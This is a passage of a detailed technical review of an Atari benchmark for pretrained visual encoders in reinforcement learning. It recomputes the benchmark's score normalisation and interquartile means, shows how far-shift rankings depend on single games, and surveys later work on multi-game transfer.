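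Kim and colleagues also report that their frozen video encoders slightly outperform a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the target game. They show this comparison only in a plot, but they list scores for a smaller network, ResNet-18. With that network, training from scratch does much better on familiar games, scoring 0.251 against 0.106 for ATC and 0.184 for CQL-D. On near games the two approaches score about the same (0.156 from scratch, 0.159 for ATC). A ResNet-50 trained from scratch may also be a weak baseline in online learning, where a network with three convolutional layers often did better.

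Adding actions to the pretraining data helps on familiar and near games after cloning, as the researchers state. But SPR scores 0.158 on near games, no better than the video objectives, so the average gain comes from behaviour cloning and inverse dynamics. The researchers also report a decline on far games, but inverse dynamics scores 0.532 there, within 0.005 of ATC. With three runs per game, that difference is too small to show that either is better.

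Pretraining with rewards gives the best results on familiar games, with CQL-M and CQL-D taking the top two places in both ways of adapting. The Decision Transformer does less well online, where it falls behind SPR and behaviour cloning.

On near games after cloning, all three reward-based encoders beat all three video encoders, averaging 0.201 against 0.156. The reward-based average is also level with the action-based average of 0.203. Online, CQL-M has the highest near-game score of all. The paper is therefore wrong about near games when it describes the reward-based objectives as lagging behind those that use actions and those that use video. Its description does fit the far games after cloning, where only the image-based encoders average lower than the reward-based ones.

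The results fit a more gradual version of the researchers' hypothesis, in which the advantage of reward-based pre-training shrinks with distance but is still present on near games. After cloning, the reward-based average is 60% above the video average on familiar games, 29% above it on near games and 15% below it on far games. Online learning gives the same order, at 81% above, 6% above and 7% below. The 7% gap means little, because all four averages on far games lie between 0.088 and 0.102.

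### Space Invaders, Assault and Surround

Kim and colleagues expect that what an encoder learns from actions and rewards in Space Invaders will help in Assault but not in Surround. The scores for these games support only part of this expectation.

In Assault, clones score 656 points with video encoders, 687 with action-based ones and 745 with reward-based ones (simple averages for each family), compared with 415 for the random encoder. This matches the explanation. In online learning, however, the random encoder scores 608 points, more than any of the pretrained encoders, and the encoder pretrained with behaviour cloning scores only 371. Chance and exploration probably decide much of the online result after so few steps. Random features are unlikely to be better for Assault, since they clearly lose when the agent learns from an expert.

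In Surround, a random player averages −9.98 and the Rainbow expert −7.81. Clones average −8.98 with video encoders, −9.03 with action-based ones and −9.07 with reward-based ones. The best single encoder, at −8.76, is inverse dynamics, which learned by predicting actions. If features for finding the player were useless in Surround, one would expect a clearer gap between the video and action-based encoders.

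The pretrained encoders do poorly on Space Invaders. Their clones score between 168 and 296 points, compared with 191 for the random encoder and 1,794 for DQN. CQL-M, the best encoder overall on familiar games, has the lowest score here. Evidently an agent can play badly even when the heat map is centred on the cannon.

### Cloning and online learning favour different encoders

An encoder that does well under one way of adapting tends to do well under the other. Kim and colleagues report Pearson correlations (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 is none) of 0.85 on ID games, 0.61 on near games and 0.63 on far games, and conclude that a well-pretrained encoder is versatile.

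Part of this agreement comes from including the random encoder, which is at or near the bottom in every column. The correlations recalculated from the paper's rounded averages are 0.85, 0.61 and 0.65, close to the reported values. Without the random encoder, they fall to 0.81, 0.45 and 0.37. With 11 encoders, the last two could easily arise by chance. So the two tests agree on which encoders suit familiar games and that pretrained encoders are better than a random one, but together they give little guidance on which pretrained encoder to pick for a new game.

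One possible reason is that an encoder's score partly reflects how closely its pretraining resembles the adaptation method. On the near games, the top three encoders after cloning are behaviour cloning, inverse dynamics and the Decision Transformer, which all learned by predicting the player's action, the same kind of task as cloning the expert. Online, these three fall to eighth, fifth and last among the 11 pretrained encoders. Online adaptation uses Rainbow, which learns action values, and the encoders pretrained to estimate values, CQL-M and CQL-D, come first and third. The pattern is not perfect, since SPR estimates no values and comes second online.

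In robotics, *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure for ranking frozen visual encoders without training a policy, and compares it with the published success rates of 14 encoders. The measure correlates strongly with success under behaviour cloning and under one form of reinforcement learning. It shows no positive correlation under another training method, but earlier researchers had found that method's results too variable across random seeds to evaluate encoders reliably. The Atari benchmark's online scores may have the same weakness because they come from three seeds and 50,000 steps.

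### Changing the data and the network

Kim and colleagues repeated the cloning test with four objectives, changing one aspect of the pretraining at a time. Each cell gives scores on in-distribution, near and far games, in that order.

| Pretraining | CURL | ATC | Behaviour cloning | CQL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: mixed play, 10 million transitions, ResNet-50 | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.23 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.19 / 0.49 |
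| Early play only | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.14 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.15 / 0.42 |
| "Expert" play only | 0.11 / 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.49 | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.19 / 0.38 |
| 1 million transitions | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.58 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.19 / 0.38 |
| 100 million transitions | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.14 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.16 / 0.50 |
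| ResNet-18 | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.11 / 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.53 |

The first change is to the skill of the players in the recordings. The standard data mixes the first ten checkpoints, the early set uses the first two, and the "expert" set uses the ninth and tenth. (These agents are experts only compared with the earlier ones, since DQN's training continues to checkpoint 50.) Moving from mixed to expert data raises all four scores on familiar games and lowers all four on far games, most of all for behaviour cloning and CQL-D. The researchers suggest that skilled play is repetitive, so the encoder overfits to the objects and situations in the recordings.

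With every objective, early, unskilled play also gives lower scores on far games than mixed play, which supports the claim about variety. The early and expert sets each come from two checkpoints per run and the mixed set from ten, so the range of players may matter more than their skill. On near games, the choice of data makes little difference to behaviour cloning and has no consistent effect on the other objectives.

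More data helps on familiar games, especially for the objectives that use actions or rewards. Going from 1 million to 100 million transitions more than doubles the ID score for both behaviour cloning and CQL-D. Part of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million may come from longer training, because runs at both sizes make 100 passes over the data, so the smaller dataset gets only a tenth as many updates. The 100-million run makes ten passes, which gives it as many updates as the standard 10-million run.

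On far games, the advantage of pretraining on video over pretraining with rewards shrinks as the dataset grows. The score for ATC, which uses video, falls from 0.582 to 0.537 to 0.509, while the score for CQL-D, which uses rewards, rises from 0.384 to 0.486 to 0.504, leaving the two nearly level at 100 million transitions. Kim and colleagues take this experiment as further support for video on far games. ATC does still come first, but the trend raises the possibility that its lead depends largely on the dataset being small. Testing that would require more pretraining runs and, for the largest dataset, probably more passes over the data.

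A larger network also helps on familiar and near games. The researchers call its effect on far games unclear, but ResNet-18 has a higher average than ResNet-50 there with each of the four objectives and with random weights (0.113 against 0.052). On this evidence, a developer who expects unfamiliar games would have no reason to choose the larger network, which has more than twice as many layers and twice the width.

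Individual scores in these experiments suggest how noisy the benchmark is. With the standard CURL encoder, clones score −20.6 in Pong, about as badly as a random player. With the four ResNet-50 versions of CURL trained on other data, including the one trained on a tenth as much, they score between −9.8 and −2.7. There is no obvious reason why the standard data should be so much worse. An unlucky pretraining run would explain the gap, but repeating only the adaptation would not reveal it as the cause.

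Despite this noise, the order of the four objectives is surprisingly stable. In all six rows, CQL-D comes first on familiar games and ATC comes first on far games. Behaviour cloning comes first on near games in five of the six. This stability makes it less likely that the main ranking is a fluke of one dataset or network size. It is weaker evidence about far games in general, because every row uses the same five far games, the same expert frames and only cloning. In robotics, such rankings can change with the rest of the system. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) finds that the best visual encoder for a small robot-control model is not reliably the best for a larger one.

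Based on their results, Kim and colleagues' conference slides recommend reward-based objectives if the new tasks are identical to those in pretraining, action-based ones if they are similar, and video if they are unknown or may be novel. The evidence for the first recommendation is solid. For similar tasks, reward-based objectives look just as good as action-based ones on average. The recommendation of video for novel tasks is based on the cloning results, so it applies only where someone can supply expert play, which is often unavailable for an unknown game.

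### Replication and later work

No independent replication of the benchmark seems to have appeared by October 2026, although dojeon-ai provides the code, the expert data for the far games and the pretrained encoders from the main experiment. Other researchers could freeze these encoders and test them on more far games without repeating the pretraining. Checking whether luck in the pretraining affected the results would take much more work, starting with a download of 600 to 700 gigabytes.

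Results from Pokémon Red are some evidence against Kim and colleagues' untested belief that their video encoders would do even better if they could keep learning on the new game. In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti pretrained an encoder on recorded play of Pokémon Red and then trained agents with PPO. The encoder combines the screen with the contents of the game's memory and learns by predicting features instead of pixels. From 48 starting positions not used in training, agents with the frozen encoder collected two to eight times as much reward as the alternatives, which included fine-tuning the whole encoder.

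These were new situations in a familiar game, where the pretrained features already fit what is on the screen. In a game like Surround, there is more to gain from further training, but the Pokémon result shows that further training does not always help. Early in reinforcement learning, updates based on poor play and inaccurate value estimates may damage good features before the agent has learned to use them.

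## How the scores are computed, and what the far-shift ranking rests on

After cloning, ATC has the highest far-shift score in the benchmark, 0.537, just ahead of inverse dynamics at 0.532. Each score combines 15 runs in five games by rescaling the results and then trimming the extremes. With so few games, both steps affect which encoder ranks first.

### Putting different games on one scale

Raw scores can't be averaged across games, because a good agent might score thousands of points in Klax and still lose at Surround. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual remedy, which is to rescale each score linearly between two reference points:

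$$x=\frac{s-s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{ref}}-s_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *s* is the raw score, *s*<sub>random</sub> is the score of a random player and *s*<sub>ref</sub> is the score of a reference agent, often an average human.

Kim and colleagues use published DQN scores as the reference for the familiar and near games. For the far games, they use the scores of the Rainbow agent that supplied the expert play for cloning, so a score of 1 there means the clone plays as well as the agent it copied.

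The reference agent was not strong in every game. In Surround it still loses badly and beats random play by only 2.17 points, so one point there is worth 0.46 on the normalised scale. One point is worth 0.22 in Human Cannonball and 0.0005 in Klax. The reference agent's scores therefore determine how much a point counts in each game, and points count for more where it learned little.

Rusu and colleagues divide each score by a specialist's because the versions differ both in how they award points and in how hard they are to learn. But this can make a version look easy to transfer to when the specialist does badly on it. In Space Invaders, making the aliens invisible affected the specialists' own scores more than any other factor (*F* = 1,001, against 314 for fast bombs). This may partly explain why the default agent reached 33% with invisible aliens and only 15% with fast bombs.

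### When the reference agent loses to random play

In three of the 50 familiar games, the published DQN score is lower than the random player's: Asteroids (698 against 719), Elevator Action (440 against 4,387) and Private Eye (−16 against 25). This makes the denominator of the formula negative, which reverses the order of the agents. In Elevator Action, for example, the clone with a random encoder scores 0.3 points and the clone with the Decision Transformer encoder scores 3,014, but the formula would give the first 1.11 and the second 0.35.

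Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting the lower of the two reference scores to 0 and the higher to 1. The two clones then get −0.11 and 0.65, which puts them in the right order. But 1 now stands for random play and 0 for the trained agent, so a clone that copied a DQN expert perfectly would get about 0.

Swapping the references doesn't help when they are nearly equal. In Asteroids they are only 20.7 points apart, so CQL-D's score of 998 becomes 14.5 and MAE's score of 603 becomes −4.6. In Montezuma's Revenge, both references and every encoder's score are 0, so the formula gives 0/0, and no other formula could rank the encoders on that game either.

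These problems don't arise in the far games, where Rainbow always beats random play. In the familiar games, they would badly distort an ordinary average. CQL-D's score of 14.5 in Asteroids alone would add 0.29 to its mean over 50 games, almost as much as its published score of 0.316.

### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean limits the influence of such outliers. It pools the normalised scores of all runs in all games, sorts them from lowest to highest, and averages the middle part:

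$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{K-k}x_{(i)},\qquad k=\lfloor K/4\rfloor$$

*K* is the total number of runs, *x*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th lowest score, and *k* is the number of runs dropped at each end. For the far games, a quarter of the 15 runs is 3.75, so *k* depends on the rounding. The trimmed-mean function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, rounds down. This drops three runs at each end and leaves nine, which fits the published far scores.

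Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM over both the mean and the median. A few games can dominate the mean. In one comparison on 55 Atari games, two agents had normalised scores above 50 in James Bond. The median can miss failures, since an agent could score zero in nearly half the games without changing it. The researchers also ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that a reliable median would take roughly 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than most projects can do. The IQM had much narrower confidence intervals for the same number of runs.

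Trimming works best with many games. For the 50 familiar games, the IQM keeps 76 of 150 runs, so the three runs from any one game make up at most 4% of the result. For the far games, the three runs from one game can make up a third. The documentation for evaluma, a Python package that ranks methods across datasets, advises treating results as exploratory in a similar case, where trimming 25% at each end of five datasets leaves only three.

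### Which games decide the far-shift score

The table applies the formula to the published average for each game. Except for the last column, its figures are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Encoder | Basic Math | Human Cannonball | Surround | Klax | Othello | Published IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.794 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.006 | 1.096 | 0.537 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.005 | 0.025 | 0.563 | 0.012 | 1.109 | 0.532 |
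| SiamMAE | 0.979 | −0.006 | 0.495 | 0.006 | 1.110 | 0.496 |
| CQL-D | 0.930 | 0.059 | 0.442 | 0.010 | 1.111 | 0.486 |
| R3M-style loss | 0.951 | −0.011 | 0.460 | 0.031 | 1.108 | 0.483 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.753 | 0.164 | 0.402 | 0.019 | 1.104 | 0.440 |
| Random encoder | 0.145 | −0.083 | −0.006 | 0.002 | 1.104 | 0.052 |

The Othello scores can't be used to compare the encoders. A random player averages −21.32 and Rainbow −2.01, but the clone with an untrained, frozen encoder averages −0.007, which normalises to about 1.10, and clones with the other encoders score nearly the same. The clones probably haven't learned to play Othello well. In online learning, the agent with the random encoder averages exactly zero over 300 games, so perhaps it stalls and the games end before either side scores.

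In Klax, by contrast, the best clone, which uses the R3M-style encoder, scores only 66.8 points, about 0.03 of Rainbow's 2,124.75. The greyscale conversion may partly explain the low score, since Klax is about matching colours. This is an inference, and it can't be the whole explanation if Rainbow also learned from greyscale images, as is standard.

The three Othello runs are therefore usually at the top of the sorted list and the three Klax runs at the bottom, and trimming removes both. That leaves Basic Math, Human Cannonball and Surround. For ATC, the average of the three is

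$$\frac{0.794+0.387+0.428}{3}\approx 0.537$$

which matches the published IQM. For encoders that fail at Human Cannonball, trimming removes some of those runs instead of Klax runs. This changes little, since both are close to zero.

ATC ranks first because of its score in Human Cannonball, where its clones average 2.81 points, compared with 1.81 for the next best encoder and 1.08 for random play. Four of the pretrained encoders score slightly below random play. Inverse dynamics, SiamMAE, CQL-D and the R3M-style encoder all do better than ATC in the other four games, although the differences in Othello mean little.

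### Leaving out one game at a time

A simple test of the ranking is to leave out each game in turn and recalculate the IQM from the game averages. The results are approximate because the actual IQM trims individual runs, not game averages.

| Game left out | Games that mainly decide the score | First place | ATC's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Cannonball or Klax | Basic Math and Surround | Inverse dynamics (0.784) | Fifth (0.611) |
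| Basic Math or Othello | Human Cannonball and Surround | ATC (0.408) | First |
| Surround | Basic Math and Human Cannonball | ATC (0.591) | First |

Without Human Cannonball, ATC falls to fifth, behind inverse dynamics, SiamMAE, the R3M-style encoder and CQL-D. Leaving out Klax has the same effect, even though every encoder scores close to zero on it. With Klax gone, Human Cannonball becomes the lowest-scoring game for every encoder, so trimming removes it.

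A different reference agent could also change the winner. If Rainbow had learned to score only 100 points in Klax, the R3M-style encoder's 66.8 points would normalise to 0.67 instead of 0.03. Klax would then count towards the encoder's IQM, raising it to about 0.69 and moving the encoder from fifth place to first.

This sensitivity also appears without trimming. Kim and colleagues report the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of 1, which trims nothing but counts scores above 1 as 1. ATC comes first on this measure too, with 0.477 against 0.486 for inverse dynamics (lower is better). Without Human Cannonball, ATC's gap is roughly 0.44 and that of inverse dynamics is roughly 0.36, and ATC is again fifth. The ranking is sensitive because there are only five games and one of them is an outlier for ATC.

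The online results are just as sensitive to a single game. Inverse dynamics leads on the far games with a score of 0.160, but without Human Cannonball it drops to third, behind the Decision Transformer and CURL.

### What holds up

These calculations undermine the claim that ATC is the best encoder for unfamiliar games, but they do much less damage to the claim that pretraining helps. Without Human Cannonball, even the weakest pretrained encoder, MAE, scores 0.35 after cloning, compared with 0.07 for the random encoder.

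The order of the data types also stays the same whichever of the five games is left out. Without Human Cannonball, for example, video averages 0.68, actions 0.65, rewards 0.61 and images 0.42. However, each average covers only two or three objectives, and the scores of individual encoders overlap a lot across data types. Without Human Cannonball, inverse dynamics, which uses actions, beats every video encoder, while the other two action-based encoders do worse than all the video encoders.

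The experiments with other datasets and a smaller network are some evidence in ATC's favour, because they show that more than one ATC encoder can produce a high score in Human Cannonball. Kim and colleagues pretrained six ATC encoders in all. Clones using three of them score 2.68 to 2.83 in that game, and clones using the other three score 1.41 to 1.65. The scores have no obvious relation to the amount of pretraining data, since the encoder trained on 1 million transitions scores 2.83 and the one trained on 100 million scores 1.65. If the standard encoder had scored 1.65, its IQM would have been about 0.45, enough for fifth place.

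ATC's lead over the three other objectives in these experiments also mostly holds without Human Cannonball. It still comes first in four of the six settings, while CQL-D leads with the standard data and with 100 million transitions. ATC's standard encoder also has the lowest Basic Math score of the six. So ATC may well be a good choice for unfamiliar games, but the evidence doesn't show it is better than inverse dynamics or SiamMAE, both of which the extra experiments leave out.

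### Three runs and five games

Kim and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap. The bootstrap draws three runs at random, with replacement, from each game's three runs, calculates the IQM, and repeats this many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting IQMs.

With three runs per game, a draw can contain only ten different combinations of runs for that game. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on an algorithm they had run 200 times and found that intervals from three runs are too narrow. The intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game.

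The ranking also depends on the choice of games, and more runs would not change that. The bootstrap resamples the runs but always uses the same five games, so its intervals estimate how much the scores might change if someone repeated the adaptation on those games. They don't estimate how well an encoder would do on five other unfamiliar games, which is what a developer would want to know. Leaving out one game gives a rough idea of that uncertainty, and doing so can change which encoder ranks first.

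The researchers also picked the five unfamiliar games by hand rather than at random. A selection with more games like Human Cannonball, or more like Surround, could favour a different encoder.

### A better far-shift test

The most useful change would be to test more games, chosen by a rule fixed before the researchers see any results. Each new game needs its own expert, and comparing 12 encoders in both ways of adapting takes 240 training runs per game with ten runs each, or 72 with three runs each. If resources are limited, extra games would probably help more than extra runs, since the ranking changes when one game is left out.

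The results should include every run in every game. The published tables give averages over three runs, so readers can't tell whether all three ATC clones did well in Human Cannonball or one did very well. Individual runs would also show which results the IQM trims. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which makes it easy to see when two encoders are good at different games.

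Researchers should also put confidence intervals on the difference between two encoders. Separate intervals for ATC and inverse dynamics can overlap without settling whether one is better. Another measure that Agarwal and colleagues suggest is the probability of improvement,

$$\text{PI}=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_M}{M}$$

where each *p* is the chance that a run with the first encoder beats a run with the second in one of the *M* games. It doesn't depend on the reference agent, because comparing two scores from the same game requires no rescaling. It ignores the size of the difference, however, so it would count a tiny lead in Othello as much as ATC's large lead in Human Cannonball. It works best alongside the IQM.

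Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling scores in Procgen, a collection of 16 computer-generated games, using estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores. They found that dividing by the score of PPO, a common baseline agent, let a few games dominate the average. Fixed limits would also prevent a weak Rainbow agent from making each point in Surround count for too much.

Beating a frozen random encoder doesn't show that using pretrained features is better than learning new ones. A far-shift test therefore also needs a baseline trained from scratch on the same 50,000 frames or steps, with scores for every game. Kim and colleagues report these scores for their smaller network on the familiar and near games, but not on the far ones.

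## Transfer to unseen games in agents trained on many games

Studies of agents trained on many games often include a comparison with training from scratch, which the published tables of the Atari Pre-training Benchmark lack for far games. Researchers hold out a few games, fine-tune the pretrained agent on them, and compare it with an agent that starts from random weights. However, pretrained agents usually carry over more than an encoder, so a gain may come from an old policy or from a learned model of how games unfold.

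### Why more games can help or hurt

Training on many games helps when they call for the same features, as Space Invaders and Assault do, because each game supplies more examples. Training hurts when two games pull the same weights in opposite directions, which is called interference. Xu, Hansen and colleagues measure this in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by comparing the two games' gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. The measure is the cosine similarity

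$$\text{Sim}(i,\text{new})=\frac{G_i\cdot G_{\text{new}}}{\lVert G_i\rVert\,\lVert G_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

where *G*ᵢ is the gradient from an old game and *G*<sub>new</sub> the gradient from the new one. In a network with only two weights, suppose these are (−1, 1) and (1, 0). The similarity is −0.71, and a small step that lowers the old game's loss raises the new game's.

Early results were discouraging. IMPALA, a 2018 system, trained one network on 57 Atari games. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used its published results to calculate a median score of 70% on the games they had selected, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. Their own online agent, a descendant of DQN, scored 68%. Agents trained on a single game did better than any of the multi-game agents they compared. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*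 reports that earlier multi-game work on Atari had generally found negative transfer, and that attempts to reuse learned policies had covered at most a dozen games, which tended to be similar.

A low score on the training games does not imply negative transfer to a new game. A network could play each of 57 games worse than a specialist and still be a better starting point than random weights for a 58th. Tests on pairs of games measure transfer more directly, and their results are mixed. Halvagal and colleagues found that pretraining DQN on Space Invaders halved its score in Pong, while pretraining on Breakout raised it slightly.

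Some of the interference comes from the training method rather than the games. Action values can span very different ranges in different games, and a network trained to predict them with a squared error has to fit all the ranges at once. In the offline Q-learning study, replacing the squared error with a loss on a predicted distribution of returns raised the ResNet-101's median score on the same 40 games from 59.5% to 98.9%.

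Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained one network on four games by reinforcement learning from recordings. The network scored poorly on all four. They then trained a specialist for each game and had the shared network learn from the specialists' predictions, and it scored close to the specialists in three of the four games. One network could evidently learn the four games once its training targets were stable.

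### Five held-out Atari games

The main held-out experiments on Atari date from 2022, and their agents are small by current standards. Lee and colleagues trained on recordings of DQN agents in 41 games and held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They chose these five to represent mazes, ball tracking, and vertical and horizontal shooting. These are also the main genres among the 50 games Kim and colleagues used for pretraining, so the held-out games are near shifts at most, and none is as unusual as Surround or Othello.

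Their agent is a Decision Transformer with 200 million parameters. It cuts each of four frames into 36 patches and predicts the return still to come, the action and the reward. To play well after learning from mixed play, it favours high returns when it samples one:

$$\log P(R\mid\text{past})+\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

*R* is a possible return, *R*<sub>low</sub> is −20, *R*<sub>high</sub> is 100 and κ is 10. A return 12 points higher therefore gets about 2.7 times as much extra weight. The agent then picks an action that fits the sampled return.

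For each held-out game, the researchers fine-tuned the whole Decision Transformer for 100,000 updates on 1% of the game's recordings, about 500,000 transitions or nine hours of play. It did best of all the methods they tried. But the from-scratch baseline was conservative Q-learning, a different algorithm on a different network, so the gap doesn't show how much the Decision Transformer gained from the other 41 games. The Q-learning agent also did better when pretrained than when trained from scratch, which is a fairer comparison.

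Lee and colleagues also tested encoders pretrained with contrastive and masked prediction, methods similar to CURL and the masked autoencoders. These encoders did worse than the Decision Transformer, and the researchers concluded that learning to represent the screen isn't enough for good transfer. The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion because the encoders were also much smaller. In addition, the agents built on them learned the new game by behaviour cloning on unfiltered recordings, so they copied poor play along with good play. The Decision Transformer could pick out the good play, which let it beat a behaviour cloning agent with the same kind of network on 31 of the 41 training games.

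*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* gives better evidence about the encoder. The paper tested an encoder pretrained on 40 games, with new layers after it, on the same five held-out games, again with 1% of the recordings. The pretrained agent scored 45% higher than the same network trained from scratch with the same algorithm. Because the layers after the encoder were new, this positive transfer can't have come from an old policy, although the main experiments used a single seed.

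It also scored 82% higher on average than the other methods, including a frozen masked autoencoder. That comparison is less even, because the autoencoder was a different kind of network.

The benefit disappeared in a preliminary test of online learning on Space Invaders, where agents had to collect their own data and did not learn well with any of the pretrained encoders. The researchers suspect that the agents explored badly, a problem that doesn't arise when an agent learns from recordings.

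### Transferring a model of the game

Xu and colleagues did get gains from online learning with an agent that also learns how games unfold. Their method, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero, which has three parts:

$$z_t=h(s_t),\qquad (z_{t+1},\hat r_t)=g(z_t,a_t),\qquad (\hat p_t,\hat v_t)=f(z_t)$$

The encoder *h* turns the recent screens *s*ₜ into features *z*ₜ. The dynamics model *g* predicts the next features and the reward for an action *a*ₜ. The head *f* predicts which actions are promising and how valuable the situation is. The agent uses *g* to simulate sequences of actions before it makes a move.

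The first experiment used five shooting games and five maze games. The researchers pretrained an agent on four games of one genre, with about a million transitions per game, and then let it play the fifth for 100,000 steps, or about two hours. During those steps, the agent also kept training on the four old games. XTRA adjusts each old game's weight according to how often that game's gradient has a similarity above 0.1 with the new game's gradient.

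The table shows average scores over five seeds, relative to the standard EfficientZero agent trained from scratch. XTRA and the variants below the second row use the larger network.

| Agent | Shooting | Mazes | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, standard network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch, larger network | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the new game only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
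| Not pretrained, but trained on old and new games together | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| XTRA: pretrained, then trained on old and new games together | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| XTRA with equal weights for all games | 2.06 | 0.70 | 1.38 |

Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, in the third row, appears to offer almost no benefit over the standard agent, but it clearly improves on the same network trained from scratch (1.04 versus 0.79). The first comparison is relevant to someone who wants the best agent for a new game, while the second isolates the effect of pretraining. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the new game alone often erased what the network had learned, because the agent's poor early play changed the weights a lot. Continuing to train on the old games reduces this problem.

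Interference depends heavily on the game (last row). With equal weights, the agent scored 51,046 in Demon Attack, compared with 14,141 for normal XTRA and 11,523 for the standard agent, but in the maze games it did worse than an agent trained from scratch. Scores also vary a lot between runs, with XTRA's five scores in Demon Attack ranging from 8,051 to 27,574.

Even with its adjusted weights, XTRA scored lower than the standard agent in Amidar (90 points against 110) and slightly lower in Wizard of Wor.

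Another experiment varied the genre of the pretraining games. The researchers pretrained one agent on four shooting games and another on four maze games, then tested both on the same five shooting games. The agent pretrained on shooting games had a clear advantage, especially early on. The one pretrained on maze games did about as well as EfficientZero trained from scratch. XTRA's adjustable weights may have prevented the maze games from doing harm, but pretraining on those games had little benefit.

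Xu and colleagues also transferred the parts separately, again on shooting games. Transferring the pretrained encoder alone was only slightly better than training from scratch, mostly in the early stages. Transferring the encoder and dynamics model together gave most of XTRA's gain, and adding the pretrained head made no significant difference. They also transferred all three parts with the encoder frozen. That agent learned faster at first but later fell behind the version whose encoder kept training.

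This is the most direct evidence from these agents on which part matters, and it suggests that the visual features contribute only a small part of the benefit. The researchers' explanation is that a dynamics model is harder to learn from little data than a task-specific encoder. However, the dynamics model takes the encoder's features as input, so a pretrained dynamics model would be of little use with a random encoder, and the gain from adding it is partly due to the pretrained encoder. The result may also be specific to agents that plan with a learned model, since DQN and Rainbow have no dynamics model to transfer.

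The same researchers pretrained CURL, which has no dynamics model, on the same games. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.72 on the table's scale, compared with 0.74 for CURL trained from scratch. CURL was one of the weaker objectives in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, so another encoder might have gained more from pretraining.

### Reading actions from the screen

An inverse dynamics model can help train an agent for a new game even if no part of the model is used in the final agent. In *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets*, Venuto, Yang and colleagues (2022) considered a game with plenty of recorded play but few records of which buttons the player pressed. They kept the action labels for 10,000 transitions, about 12 minutes of play, and removed them from the rest of a 100-million-step dataset.

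ALPT trains an inverse dynamics model on fully labelled recordings of other games and 12 minutes of labelled play from the new game. The model then fills in the actions missing from the new game's remaining recordings, and a Decision Transformer learns to play from the completed recordings. The first experiment used Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with each game in turn as the target and the other four as sources. ALPT scored up to about five times as much as training on the target game alone, and the differences were largest in Breakout and Seaquest.

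Pretraining only the Decision Transformer on the other games did not produce these gains. Pretraining only the inverse dynamics model still worked well, even though the Decision Transformer, which plays the game, started from random weights. The agent benefited because it had better labels to learn from.

Venuto and colleagues also pretrained on Freeway alone, where the player moves up and down, and still found a benefit in games such as Breakout, where the paddle moves left and right. They suggest that the model learns something about how controlled objects move that doesn't depend on direction. This might help explain why the inverse dynamics encoder did well on unfamiliar games in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, but the two experiments are quite different. ALPT, the method Venuto and colleagues used, includes recordings of the target game in its pretraining data, so the target game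 isn't strictly unseen, although few of its recordings are labelled.

### Fine-tuning compared with meta-learning

Meta-learning trains an agent directly for quick adaptation to new tasks. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared three meta-learning methods with an agent that trains on many tasks and then fine-tunes on a new one. One method, Reptile, repeatedly trains a copy of the network on a single task and then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the copy's. PEARL and RL² adapt without changing their weights. PEARL summarises recent experience in a separate vector, while RL² does so in the network's memory.

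One study compared ordinary fine-tuning with meta-learning methods on levels of Coinrun (a game from Procgen), robot tasks and different Atari games, using Rainbow as the learning algorithm for Atari. On average, fine-tuning matched or beat the meta-learning methods in all three settings. In the robot experiments, the agents trained on ten tasks and then attempted an eleventh. Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile there and much better than PEARL or training from scratch.

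Mandi and colleagues think PEARL failed because its training tasks looked so different that the agent could recognise each one from a single image and never had to learn to infer it from experience. An agent could also recognise most Atari games this way. Earlier meta-learning research had mostly used variations of one task, such as a simulated animal running forwards or backwards, where the image doesn't reveal the goal.

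The comparison supports pretraining and fine-tuning as a method, but it says little about encoders, because the whole network transfers and keeps learning.

### Modern games

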